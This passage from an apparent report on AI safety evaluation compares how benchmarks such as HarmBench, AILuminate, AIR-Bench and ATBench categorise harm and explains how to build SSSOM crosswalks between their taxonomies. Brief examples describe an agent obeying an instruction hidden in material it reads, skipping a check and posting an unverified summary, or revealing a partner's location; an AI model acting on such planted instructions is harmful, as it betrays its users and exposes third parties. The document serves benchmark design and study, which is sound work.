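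The same design makes it harder to study a run. A run of 200 items is spread over 200 entries, and the published fields identify the response and the model but not the run. A reader would struggle to tell whether a tester had made two runs or a run had crashed. OpenEval also can't include a score from a paper that did not release its items, whereas Every Eval Ever consists mostly of such scores. OpenEval's records of judges can also lack detail. The example on its website lists the judge as "gpt-4o" and includes a checklist of criteria, but no version or prompt.

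Every Eval Ever has grown quickly since its launch in February 2026. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives a total of about 229,000 results and describes a tool that copies scores to the Hugging Face pages where people download models. The tool compares each score with those already on the model's page, reports any conflicts, and submits nothing until the user confirms. Hugging Face requires only the dataset, the task and the score, so the settings stay in the full record, which readers can reach through a link. The tool leaves out models without a Hugging Face page, including many closed models.

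Wider use will depend on the companies and leaderboards that produce the results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* notes that they can still withhold settings, but the format makes the omission visible. Batzner, who co-leads the project, expects reporting to improve once the community adopts a standard. The audit shows little sign of this, but it came only four months after the launch and covered many older results.

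Safety tests are still a small part of the effort. The copying tool supports four benchmarks, all testing knowledge or reasoning, and none of the 25 most common benchmarks in the store is mainly about safety. OpenEval covers more safety tests, with item-level results from benchmarks such as Do-Not-Answer and SALAD-Bench.

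## How safety benchmarks divide up harm

Even when two safety benchmarks store their results in the same format, their harm categories may not match. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compiles statistics on 152 text-only safety benchmarks released after 2020. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still don't fully agree on how to define safety categories and that several organisations keep their own definitions. A model's score for "hate" or "privacy" therefore depends partly on what each benchmark includes in that category.

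### The main category systems

Several of the best-known systems date from 2024, including HarmBench, the source of the requests in Zhang's judge experiment. *HarmBench* (2024) gives each request a semantic category, which is its topic, and a functional category, which is the form of the test. The functional categories are standard requests (200), requests with added context (100), copyright requests (100) and requests that combine text with an image (110). The first three add up to the 400 items that Zhang used. HarmBench is still in use, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training.

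*SALAD-Bench* (2024) appeared in the same month as HarmBench and is far larger, with about 30,000 questions for testing models, attacks and defences. It includes questions from eight older benchmarks, sorted into a taxonomy with three levels of categories. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests and has its own taxonomy. Two members of its team, Yi Zeng and Ruoxi Jia, also worked on AIR-Bench 2024, which came out about a month later with different categories.

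AIR-Bench takes its categories from a taxonomy based on company policies and on rules from the EU, the US and China, as *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) explains. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 8 government regulations and 16 company policies as the sources of the taxonomy's 314 types of risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credits AIR-Bench with making clear whose values define harm, but notes that it tests only single exchanges and does not address risks that no institution has yet written rules about.

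AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons, grades chatbots on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. An open working group agreed on the 12 hazards for version 1.0 (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). ATBench tests the models that judge agents, not the agents themselves. Each judge receives a complete trajectory and must say whether it is unsafe and, if so, where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm followed (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *ATBench*).

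| System | Version | Categories | How items get their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 2024 | 7 topics and 4 forms of test | The authors give each request one topic and one form |
| SALAD-Bench | 2024 | 6 domains, 16 tasks, 66 categories | The authors sort existing questions |
| AIR-Bench | 2024 | 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories on four levels | Language models draft prompts for each of the 314 types, and experts revise them |
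| AILuminate | 1.0 (2025) | 3 groups, 12 hazards | Three suppliers write prompts for a given hazard |
| ATBench | 1,000 trajectories (2026), up from 500 | 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes, 10 harms | Software picks the labels before writing a trajectory, and reviewers correct them |

Each item in AIR-Bench, AILuminate and ATBench was produced to fit a category chosen beforehand. The label therefore records the intended category, which may not match the finished item. Li and colleagues had five people review every ATBench trajectory, and the reviewers corrected 165 detailed labels on 129 trajectories, about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

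Some responses fit more than one category. ATBench allows one label for each of its three questions, and when several seem plausible, the annotator picks the one most central to the chain of events. AILuminate assigns each prompt to one hazard, but a response may violate the rules for several. Its annotators only have to decide whether the response is unacceptable under any hazard. If a prompt about fraud draws a response that encourages suicide, the response counts as unsafe, but the record does not have to show that the failure concerned self-harm.

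### Why the categories do not line up

HarmBench puts drugs in the same category as chemical and biological weapons. AILuminate puts illegal drug production under Nonviolent Crimes, together with theft and hacking. Grouping drugs with weapons makes sense if the concern is dangerous chemistry, while grouping them with theft makes sense if the concern is types of crime. Renaming the categories would not make the two benchmarks agree, because HarmBench's category overlaps with two of AILuminate's.

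AIR-Bench is based on laws and policies, so it includes requests that a list of dangerous topics would probably omit. One such request is to decide whether a bank customer with a credit score of 720 should get a $50,000 loan. It is in the benchmark because European, American and Chinese rules all address automated decisions about people.

Policies also change faster than harms do. Zeng and colleagues found that the two newest versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of requests about military matters and warfare, and they connect this to OpenAI's removal of that subject from its usage policy in January 2024. The timing only partly fits, since one of the two versions dates from November 2023. The case still shows a weakness of sorting harms by policy, because after the change a low refusal rate no longer conflicted with the company's own rules, although the requests were just as dangerous.

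Other divisions depend on the victim. AILuminate separates the sexual abuse of people under 18 from other sex-related crimes. Its definition of defamation covers false statements about living people and exempts statements about people who died at least 25 years ago, which leaves people who died more recently in neither group. AIR-Bench divides hate speech by the characteristic it targets, such as age, gender or occupation.

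ATBench divides harm by mechanism. In one of its trajectories, an agent follows an instruction hidden in material it reads, which makes it skip a check and post an unverified summary to the chat service Discord. The hidden instruction is the risk source, the skipped check is the failure mode, and the damage done by the false post is the harm. Li and colleagues argue that a flat list mixes these concepts, so its labels overlap. For example, if a list contained both "hidden instructions" and "misinformation", this trajectory would fit under both.

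Separate questions prevent that kind of overlap, but labelling is still hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the unsafe trajectories as unsafe, but named the right risk source for only 33.6%, the right harm for 30.2% and the right failure mode for 13.5%. Random guessing among the 14 failure modes would be right about 7% of the time. The best tested model at naming the failure mode, a small one built to diagnose agents, reached 16.5%.

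Many systems combine several principles for classifying harm. AILuminate's first two groups, physical and nonphysical hazards, describe the kind of damage. The third, contextual hazards, contains sexual content and specialised advice, both of which some chatbots are supposed to provide. A company can leave a contextual hazard out of its test if the hazard does not apply to its product. HarmBench has one set of categories for topics and another for forms of test, but copyright appears in both, so the two sets are not fully independent.

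The systems also differ in how finely they divide harms. AILuminate has one hazard for suicide and self-harm, which covers suicide, cutting and eating disorders. AIR-Bench treats the three separately, and Zeng and colleagues found that models generally refused a smaller share of requests about cutting than about suicide or eating disorders. A single category would have hidden that difference. However, finer categories have fewer prompts each. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each of its 314 types, whereas AILuminate's official set has 1,000 for each hazard.

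Categories with the same name can also have different boundaries. AIR-Bench counts text that demeans people for their occupation as hate speech. AILuminate's definition of hate expressly excludes such text, because it covers only sensitive personal characteristics and gives profession as an example of one that is not sensitive.

In AIR-Bench, moving an item to another category can change its verdict, because the judge gets a different prompt for each of the 314 types. Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between this judge and human reviewers. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.) They compare this with 0.69 for an earlier benchmark that used one judge prompt for everything. The two figures come from different sets of responses, so the gain may not be due entirely to the separate prompts.

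Benchmarks differ most in scope. Zeng and colleagues matched three benchmarks to the 45 categories on the third level of their taxonomy. HarmBench covered 12 of them, SALAD-Bench 32, and HEx-PHI, a benchmark with 11 categories drawn from the policies of OpenAI and Meta, covered 23. None covered automated decisions, non-consensual nudity or efforts to deter people from voting and other democratic participation. Categories also often split when matched to the taxonomy, as when HarmBench's seven topics spread over 12 of the 45 categories.

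These figures measure coverage of AIR-Bench's own taxonomy. AIR-Bench has prompts for every type in that taxonomy, so it was bound to rank first. A comparison based on ATBench's 14 failure modes would probably rank it much lower, because AIR-Bench tests single exchanges, which cannot show an agent misusing its tools over several turns.

### One request in four systems

Suppose a user asks for help tracking a former partner's phone without the partner knowing. The table shows how the request would probably be classified in four systems, judging by their published definitions. The fourth is SafeAtlas-VL, a dataset for training and testing models that judge the safety of images and of conversations about them.

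| System | Likely category | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Cybercrime & Unauthorized Intrusion, or Harassment & Bullying | Whether the labeller thinks first of the spyware or of the stalking |
| AILuminate | Nonviolent Crimes or Privacy | What the model's response contains |
| ATBench | User input as the risk source, and privacy as the harm | Where the risk started and how it ended |
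| SafeAtlas-VL | Influence Operations or Privacy | Which description best matches the image |

HarmBench has no privacy category, so the labeller has to classify the request by another aspect. Illegal Activities would also be defensible. The functional category could vary too. A bare question would be a standard request, while the same question inside a story about the break-up might count as contextual.

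In AILuminate, instructions for installing a tracking app belong under Nonviolent Crimes because they enable a crime. The Privacy category covers responses that contain sensitive, non-public information about a person, such as a home address, and the instructions contain none. A prompt writer who filed the request under Privacy would therefore have created an item whose typical unsafe response belongs to another hazard. If a chatbot with access to location data replied with the partner's address, the response would violate the Privacy rule as well.

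In ATBench, the request would have to become a task for an agent, perhaps one with access to a family's location-sharing account. The agent's failure would be in its behaviour if it looked up the partner's location, or in the content of its output if it only wrote instructions. Either way, the harm would be a loss of privacy. The harm would also be the same if the user had asked for something innocent and a hidden instruction in an email had made the agent reveal the location, but the risk source would be different. A developer needs to know the risk source because training a model to refuse stalkers would not stop it from obeying hidden instructions.

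*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has two subcategories that cover surveillance. Illegitimate Surveillance is listed under Influence Operations, next to election posters and the manipulation of public opinion, and Personal Privacy is listed under Privacy. The software files each image by comparing it with thousands of short descriptions and choosing the closest. The description "An image of unauthorized surveillance cameras" appears under both subcategories, so an image whose closest match is that description fits both equally well.

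All four systems could therefore contain the request, but an analyst who collected only the items labelled "privacy" might find it in just one or two.

### Merging the systems

The double entry in SafeAtlas-VL comes partly from how its taxonomy was built. Wang and colleagues started from the taxonomy of an earlier dataset, SPA-VL, which had already combined SALAD-Bench with company policies and other lists. They then added visual risks from three more sources, which gave 15 categories and 55 subcategories. They used the subcategories only to find suitable images, and a model learns to predict the 15 categories.

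The merged categories also overlap elsewhere. Racism falls under Unfair and hate speech under Toxic, so a racist insult could reasonably go in either. The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained on the data chose the right category for 2,990 of 3,900 test examples (76.7%), and it most often erred by labelling unfair content as toxic. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3%. Language models helped assign the labels, so in some of these errors the label may have been wrong or a second category equally good. The data probably understate the overlap, because Wang and colleagues had two models label each image and discarded those on which the models disagreed.

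Merging can also leave out whole kinds of harm. None of the 55 subcategories in SafeAtlas-VL is named after suicide, self-harm, sexual crimes or sexual content, although AILuminate devotes four of its 12 hazards to these subjects. The closest match is a description of "explicit nudity" under Sexism. Wang and colleagues removed images flagged as showing minors, which may explain why child abuse is missing, but not why the other subjects are.

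SafetyFlow, a system in which software agents build a benchmark without human help, merged the taxonomies of SALAD-Bench, AIR-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. Zhu and colleagues first asked a language model to invent the categories, but its proposals changed between attempts and left gaps. The merged version has 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. Its subcategory for location data, under Privacy Violations, would suit the phone-tracking request well. But AIR 2024 alone has 314 types at its most detailed level, so at least 49 of them no longer have their own subcategory. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some categories overlap. Defamation appears twice, usually for individuals in one place and for companies and other organisations in the other.

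A merged collection lets analysts pool items from several benchmarks and find duplicates. When Zhu and colleagues compared four benchmarks, about 30% of the items in each were redundant, and about 40% in AIR-Bench. Treating results on those benchmarks as independent evidence would have counted many nearly identical questions more than once.

Sorting old benchmark items into new categories takes a good deal of judgment. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, moved items from four earlier benchmarks into a taxonomy of 6 categories and 16 subcategories for models that both interpret and produce images. Three language models voted on each label, and a human committee settled the unclear cases. The team dropped items that fitted the new categories poorly, so the merged set may contain fewer of the unusual cases that made the older benchmarks useful. Some categories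 also don't apply to some tasks. Psychological manipulation, for example, applies mainly to free text and hardly at all to some image tasks. An empty cell in the results is therefore not evidence that the model was safe, because it may mean that nobody could test the category.

A new benchmark can avoid much of this work by adopting an existing set of categories. Abdelnasser and colleagues used AILuminate's 12 hazards for SalamahBench to stay compatible with other work. The benchmark contains 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Llama Guard 4, one of the models they used to judge responses, already gives its verdicts in the MLCommons categories, so they did not have to convert them to another set of categories.

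SalamahBench kept AILuminate's hazard names but reworded the definitions, which changed the scope of some categories. AILuminate's Indiscriminate Weapons category includes high-yield explosives such as cluster munitions, whereas SalamahBench's definition names only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SalamahBench also covers the use of such weapons, while AILuminate covers only their creation. For specialised advice, AILuminate lists elections along with medicine, law and finance. SalamahBench lists only the last three, but as examples, so an annotator could still include elections.

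These changes affect a minority of items, but they are easy to miss because the category names are identical. An analyst comparing the weapons scores of an Arabic model and an English one would see the same heading in both reports and have no reason to check the definitions. A team that adopts another benchmark's categories should copy the definitions word for word or state in its manifest which ones it changed.

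## Building a crosswalk between category systems

An analyst comparing those weapons scores needs to know how the two categories relate, and a table that only pairs them would not show this. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in biomedical data, where mappings between databases often don't state whether two terms are equivalent or merely related. This omission leads to wrong assumptions and makes the mappings hard to use for diagnosis or risk prediction.

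### What a mapping can assert

Crosswalks usually take their relations from SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System), a standard for describing thesauruses and subject lists. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines five relations for linking categories in different systems. A crosswalk also needs a way to record that a category has no match.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A and B are interchangeable for almost any purpose | AILuminate's hate category and a copy of it with the same definition |
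| Close | A and B are interchangeable for some purposes | The weapons categories of AILuminate and SalamahBench |
| Broader | B covers all of A and more | A is eating disorders in AIR-Bench, B is suicide and self-harm in AILuminate |
| Narrower | A covers all of B and more | The same pair in reverse |
| Related | A and B are connected but are different kinds of thing | Hacking as the topic of a request, and loss of privacy as a harm |
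| No match | The other system has no category for A | Automated decisions in AIR-Bench, looked up in HarmBench |

The direction is easy to get wrong. In SKOS, "A broadMatch B" means that B is the broader category.

"Close" is the least useful relation. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a guide from the group that maintains the SSSOM format, calls it hazy and advises against it, because a mapper could apply it literally to most pairs. The guide also says that mappings should be fit for a purpose and that it is never a good idea to call them correct or wrong. For example, someone comparing scores may care a great deal about a difference that someone searching for test items can ignore.

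SKOS has no relation for two categories that overlap without either containing the other. Such pairs are common in safety benchmarks. For example, HarmBench's chemical and biological category and AILuminate's Nonviolent Crimes overlap on drugs. Recording the pair as "related" would not show that some items belong to both. A mapper can define a relation called "overlaps", since SSSOM software must accept any relation.

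### Which relations chain

A mapping from system 1 to system 2 can be joined with one from system 2 to system 3 for some relations between categories but not others. The table treats each category as a set of items.

| From A to B | From B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Exact | Broader | C is broader than A |
| Broader | Broader | C is broader than A |
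| Close | Close | Nothing certain |
| Broader | Narrower | Nothing |
| Narrower | Broader | A and C overlap, if B contains any items |

Close matches don't chain because their differences can add up. Suppose four categories have 100 items each, and each shares 90 with the next. The first and third could share as few as 80 items, and the first and fourth as few as 70. W3C says it doesn't let close matches chain in order to avoid such compound errors.

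Following a broader match and then a narrower one can link categories that don't overlap. AIR-Bench's suicide category has a broader match in AILuminate's suicide and self-harm hazard, which has a narrower match in AIR-Bench's eating disorders category. Joining the two matches would link suicide to eating disorders, which AIR-Bench treats as separate categories.

W3C allows only exact matches to chain, which is stricter than the table. Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules* also chains broader and narrower matches because the result will nearly always hold, though it notes that SKOS does not allow this. The result can be wrong if mappers use "broader" loosely. For example, somebody might file stalking under privacy violations, and privacy violations under data protection. Chaining would then put stalking under data protection, which has little to do with following a person down the street.

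Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues tested chained mappings in *Lost in Translation?* (2010). They joined pairs of equivalence or near-equivalence mappings between medical vocabularies, museum vocabularies and library subject lists, and had experts check samples. The experts judged 74% to 92% of the chained mappings to be exact or close, depending on the vocabularies. Chaining didn't always reduce accuracy. Direct mappings between the German and American library lists were right 54% of the time, while those chained through the French list were right 89% of the time. However, chaining produced only 132 mappings, compared with 2,334 direct ones, so the chained ones were probably the easier cases.

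The chained mappings that comparing words could not have found were less reliable. In the medical data, where chaining linked "cranial skeleton" to "skull" through "cranium", about 68% of such mappings were right. Harm categories have vaguer boundaries than bones, so chained mappings between them will probably be right less often.

*Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a longer chain of mappings. Software grouped attacks on a chatbot into topics, and the researchers then mapped the topics to main risks through two intermediate sets of labels. They mapped a topic with the typical words "drug" and "cocaine" to "Making & Smuggling Drugs", then to "Illegal Drugs and Substances", and finally to "Malicious Uses". The last two steps lead to broader categories, so they can be chained. The first step may not lead to a broader category, because a topic about cocaine could also include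 questions about taking it. This problem is hard to spot because the mapping gives each label a target without stating how the two are related.

### SSSOM

SSSOM is a table format in which each row is one mapping. Mapping Commons publishes two references for it. *The SSSOM data model* lists four mandatory fields: the two categories, the relation between them and a justification. *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* describes dozens of optional fields. The following row is invented but uses real field names.

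| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_id` | airbench:eating-disorders | The category to map |
| `predicate_id` | skos:broadMatch | The relation |
| `object_id` | ailuminate:suicide-self-harm | The category in the other system |
| `mapping_justification` | semapv:ManualMappingCuration | How somebody arrived at the mapping |
| `author_id` | The mapper's identifier | Who is responsible |
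| `reviewer_id` | The reviewer's identifier | Who confirmed it |
| `confidence` | 0.95 | How sure the mapper is, from 0 to 1 |
| `subject_source_version` | 2024 | The version of the first system |
| `object_source_version` | 1.0 | The version of the second system |
| `comment` | The AILuminate definition names eating disorders | The reason, in words |

The justification field usually records only a method, such as manual work or automatic matching. A mapper should therefore always fill in the comment too, quoting the part of the definition that supports the mapping so that a later reader can check it.

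SSSOM has two ways to record a negative result. The value `sssom:NoTermFound` in place of the second category means the mapper looked and found no match, whereas a missing row could also mean that nobody looked. The modifier "Not" denies one specific relation, which is useful for categories that have the same name but different definitions.

Mappings that software derives from other mappings need an additional field. Hoyt's *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* proposes `derived_from`, which lists the mappings used to derive a new one. The format's development documentation, Mapping Commons' *Inference*, now includes this field. For example, if a new benchmark copies AILuminate's self-harm definition, software can combine the row above with an exact match between the two self-harm categories to derive a mapping in which the new category is also broader than eating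 disorders. If the new benchmark's definition later changes to exclude eating disorders, the exact match becomes wrong, and users can find the mappings that depended on it through `derived_from`.

Each reference in `derived_from` also has to record whether the earlier mapping was positive or negative. Otherwise, software could read "A is an exact match for B" and "B is not an exact match for C", ignore the "not", and conclude that A matches C.

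### Making the table

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) covers 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, which label harm in at least ten ways. It maps all the labels to six categories, and its mapping rules are a good basis for a general procedure.

1. Fix the version of both systems and save copies of their definitions.
2. Read the definitions and a sample of items from each category. Onuoha and colleagues map a label only if its own definition falls within one of their categories, whatever its name.
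3. Have two people choose the relations independently.
4. Measure their agreement before they discuss anything.
5. Resolve the disputes, with a third person if necessary, and write down the reasons.
6. Keep the native label of every item beside the new one, so that readers who disagree with a mapping can make their own.
7. Record "no match" where it applies. Onuoha and colleagues mark such labels as outside their framework and don't force them into a category.
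8. Give the table a version number, and supersede rows instead of overwriting them.

Reading twenty items from each category would often reveal a boundary that the definition leaves unclear.

Mapping Commons estimates that a mapping takes 10 to 30 minutes if it must have almost no errors, while a quick check of a mapping that software has proposed takes 10 to 100 seconds. Making one careful mapping for each of AIR-Bench's 314 types would take each person 52 to 157 hours. Someone who only wants to find test items about fraud doesn't need that much care, but a regulator who will use the result to compare companies probably does.

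Onuoha and colleagues had one person assess each dataset in each language, then reviewed the flagged cases together. Their written reasons let readers dispute a decision, but because only one person made each initial assessment, they did not measure how often a second person would have decided differently.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who choose relations will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

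κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two people agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. To get p_e, multiply the two people's rates for each relation and add up the products. Suppose both chose "no match" for 40% of the pairs, "broader" for 30%, "narrower" for 20% and "exact" for 10%. Then

p_e = 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

If they agreed on 80% of the pairs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.71. This means they achieved 71% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Tordai and colleagues report similar values, from 0.70 to 0.85, for the experts who checked their chains.

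Kappa is most useful when one answer dominates. If the mappers compare every category in one system with every category in the other, most pairs will have no match. Suppose two mappers each mark 95 of 100 pairs as "no match" and five as "broader", and agree on 96 pairs. Only three of the pairs they agree on are marked "broader". Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so kappa is only 0.58.

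Crosswalks are often too short for a precise kappa. With 20 rows, 80% agreement and 30% chance agreement, the 95% range for kappa runs from about 0.46 to 0.96. The simple version of kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so a disagreement between "exact" and "close" counts as much as one between "exact" and "no match". For a short table, publishing both people's original choices beside the kappa is more informative than publishing kappa alone.

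### A worked crosswalk

The example below compares the six categories of Onuoha and colleagues with the eight hazard dimensions in *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). *DANGERLENS* sorts test prompts into these dimensions to study dangerous concepts inside models that give safe answers. The relations below are judgments based on the two sets of published definitions.

| DangerLens dimension | Relation | Category of Onuoha and colleagues | Reason |
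|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, suicide and self-destructive enablement | Exact | Self-harm | Both cover suicide, self-injury and encouragement of them |
| Hate, discrimination and targeted harassment | Narrower | Hate speech | Attacks on group identity are one part of the dimension |
| Hate, discrimination and targeted harassment | Narrower | Harassment | Humiliation and intimidation are another part |
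| Deception, manipulation and information integrity | Narrower | Misinformation | The dimension also covers impersonation and covert influence |
| Sexual, child and vulnerable-person exploitation | Overlaps | Sexual content | Only the second includes consensual adult material |
| Violence, weapons and hazardous physical acts | Overlaps | Extremism | Only the first includes violence without a political or communal motive |
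| Cyber intrusion, malware and infrastructure disruption | No match | None | None of the six definitions mentions computers |

The self-harm row is the only exact match, and a strict mapper could dispute it. Onuoha and colleagues include content that normalises "disordered behaviour", which presumably covers eating disorders, while the DangerLens definition refers to self-directed injury. The difference is small enough to ignore when finding test items, but "close" might be the safer label for comparing scores if one benchmark contains many items on dieting.

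The dimension for hate and harassment splits into two categories in the other system. An analyst can move all of that system's hate speech items into this dimension, but somebody has to read each of the dimension's items to move them in the other direction. The harassment row is also less certain than the hate row, because Onuoha and colleagues define harassment to include a single insult against one person, and it isn't clear that every such insult counts as humiliation or intimidation.

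Onuoha and colleagues ran into the problem in the violence row. LSR, a Hausa test, contains native-written prompts about physical violence against individuals. Their extremism category requires an ideological or communal motive, so they recorded those prompts as outside the framework, even though violence is an obvious safety concern.

Two other DangerLens dimensions, privacy abuse and financial crime, have no match among the six categories. Yang and colleagues separate privacy abuse from cyber abuse by the method used. The earlier request to track a former partner's phone would count as cyber abuse if it involved installing spyware, and as privacy abuse if it involved only misusing data the user already had.

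### Whole categories or single items

A crosswalk maps the categories of one system to those of another, and each item then gets the new category that corresponds to its old one. In DangerLens, Yang and colleagues assigned each native category to a dimension according to how the harm happens or whom it affects, and the prompts inherited that dimension without anyone relabelling them. A manifest records each prompt's origin and native category, so others can redo the assignment. The published table lists the benchmarks that inspired each dimension, but not how each native category relates to that dimension.

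Inherited labels suit that study better than they would suit many others, because Yang and colleagues compare versions of a model with different training histories on the same prompts. Any mislabeled prompt is therefore in the wrong dimension for every version. This hardly affects the overall comparison, but the result for a single hazard may partly reflect prompts that belong to another.

Mapping errors matter more when an analyst uses the new categories to describe a benchmark's content. If somebody mapped all 56 of HarmBench's chemical and biological items to AILuminate's Indiscriminate Weapons, every item on drugs would be mislabeled as a weapons item. Reading and categorizing each item separately would take about an hour, at a minute each, and would remove most of the error.

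For a benchmark with very detailed categories, labelling every item may take no longer than mapping the categories carefully. At a minute each, labelling AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts would take 95 hours, which is within the range of 52 to 157 hours for mapping its 314 types. The minute per prompt is a guess, and long agent trajectories would take far longer to label.

Onuoha and colleagues map whole labels rather than individual items. One Hausa dataset labels posts only as offensive or not. The "offensive" label covers both hate speech and harassment, so they record it under both categories and flag the split. This shows the uncertainty but not how many posts belong to each category. Their summary table lists the label only under harassment, so readers need the full audit data to see the split.

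This also affects how to read their main finding on coverage, that no native-language material in Hausa or Swahili covers self-harm or sexual content. None of those datasets has a label for either subject, but the posts labelled abusive could still include a few that urge someone to commit suicide. Someone would have to read the posts to find out.

Relabelling every item also introduces errors. Onuoha and colleagues list a collection of 101,014 Swahili tweets, whose creators merged earlier datasets and had native speakers relabel them. The reported kappa rose from 0.435 to 0.552, which still leaves considerable disagreement. With that much disagreement, the new labels may be no better than those a good crosswalk would assign.

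A sensible compromise is to assign items by category where the relation is exact or broader, and to read them one by one where a category splits or overlaps. To move items from the six categories into the DangerLens dimensions, one could transfer self-harm, hate speech, harassment and misinformation as whole categories and read only the items in sexual content and extremism.

### IBM's AI Atlas Nexus

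Software can reduce the work by proposing mappings. IBM's open-source tool AI Atlas Nexus stores several category systems and the links between them. According to IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus*, these include IBM's own AI Risk Atlas, the MIT AI Risk Repository, NIST's profile for generative AI, AIR 2024, AILuminate and a list of security risks from OWASP. IBM describes the mappings as proposed and keeps them as SSSOM tables, as its *Contributing a taxonomy* explains.

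*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant for companies as well as researchers. A user enters a planned use of AI and gets a list of likely risks with measures against them. A loose mapping does little harm there, because the worst result is usually an irrelevant suggestion, but the same mapping could be far too loose for comparing safety scores.

IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* describes two ways to draft mappings automatically. One converts risk descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looks for descriptions with similar embeddings. The other asks a language model whether two risks might be related. Neither method determines how the risks are related. "Suicide" and "self-harm" would have similar embeddings whether the categories were equal or one contained the other, and knowing only that two categories are related isn't enough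 to move items between systems.

No published study seems to measure how often these drafts are right. Tordai and colleagues measured the accuracy of older automatic methods. They found that 99% of mappings were right when software matched the preferred names of two medical terms, but only 36% were right when it matched a synonym of one term with a synonym of the other. The two kinds of match could look equally convincing in a table without a justification field.

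A laboratory that uses automatic drafts can measure their accuracy by having two people map a random sample of pairs without seeing the drafts. As with transcript scanners, the sample should include pairs for which the software proposed nothing, so that the laboratory also finds matches the software missed.

### One standard or many systems

Benchmarks that use the same categories don't need a crosswalk. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small model for detecting unsafe text, argues that home-made categories produce verdicts that nobody can compare or cite. It therefore bases the model's seven categories on AILuminate's. Abdelnasser and colleagues also note that several leading laboratories have used the MLCommons categories as a reference, and that developers have built safeguards and datasets on them.

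A common standard also saves work. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), the MIT repository draws its 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. Connecting every pair of these would take 2,701 crosswalks (74 × 73 / 2), while connecting each one to a common standard would take only 74.

Mapping benchmarks through a shared standard saves less work than it appears to, because many of the mappings can't be combined to link one benchmark to another. If two benchmarks each have a category narrower than the standard's "self-harm", their mappings to the standard don't show how the two categories relate to each other. Analysts can report both results under the standard's heading, but they can't treat the two categories as equivalent.

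Teams that choose a standard tend to change it, as SalamahBench's team did. Two of the text-detection model's seven categories go beyond AILuminate, and a third is a superset of one AILuminate hazard. That model is easier to compare with AILuminate than SalamahBench is, because its developers published a table marking these differences.

The main argument for keeping many category systems is that they serve different purposes. A law, a chatbot benchmark and an agent benchmark divide harm differently for good reasons, and a single list would suit at most one of them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) compares the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It argues that most crosswalks between such documents match individual requirements but neglect differences in legal status, in whom the rules address and in what counts as a risk, so a mapping can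 fail without anyone noticing. The paper's own scheme lists the three frameworks' risk verdicts side by side without merging them, and keeps its mappings under version control.

Many category systems can be used together only if people publish careful crosswalks, and not everyone does. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) includes a table that links the risks in the EU's code of practice to AILuminate's hazards. It pairs "cyber offence" with intellectual property violations and with privacy violations. Neither pair is an exact match, since a chatbot can reproduce a protected novel or reveal a home address without any hacking, but the table has no column for how the paired categories relate. Adding one would have taken little space and made the limits of each pair clear.

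*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a paper on models that check the behaviour of agents, keeps ATBench's three questions, about risk source, failure mode and harm, and changes only the detailed categories for each new setting. The paper argues that this keeps results comparable at the level of the three questions. They are comparable only in a limited sense, because choosing the right failure mode from a list of 14 is harder than choosing it from a list of five.

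It is probably best to report safety benchmark results under a common standard, keep the native labels and publish the crosswalk between them. The standard gives readers familiar headings, and the native labels preserve distinctions that the standard lacks. Crosswalks would be necessary even if everyone adopted the standard, because its maintainers will revise it. For example, if MLCommons moved drug production out of Nonviolent Crimes, a laboratory would have to map the old version to the new one before comparing this year's results with last year's.

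## Comparing results across mapped benchmarks

Even a perfect crosswalk shows only that two categories cover the same harm, so their scores may not be comparable. The reasoning version of OLMo 3, for example, was unsafe about twice as often on AILuminate as on SORRY-Bench, although Latif and colleagues used the same judge for both. A reader who thought the two rates came from different models would probably conclude that one model was twice as safe as the other.

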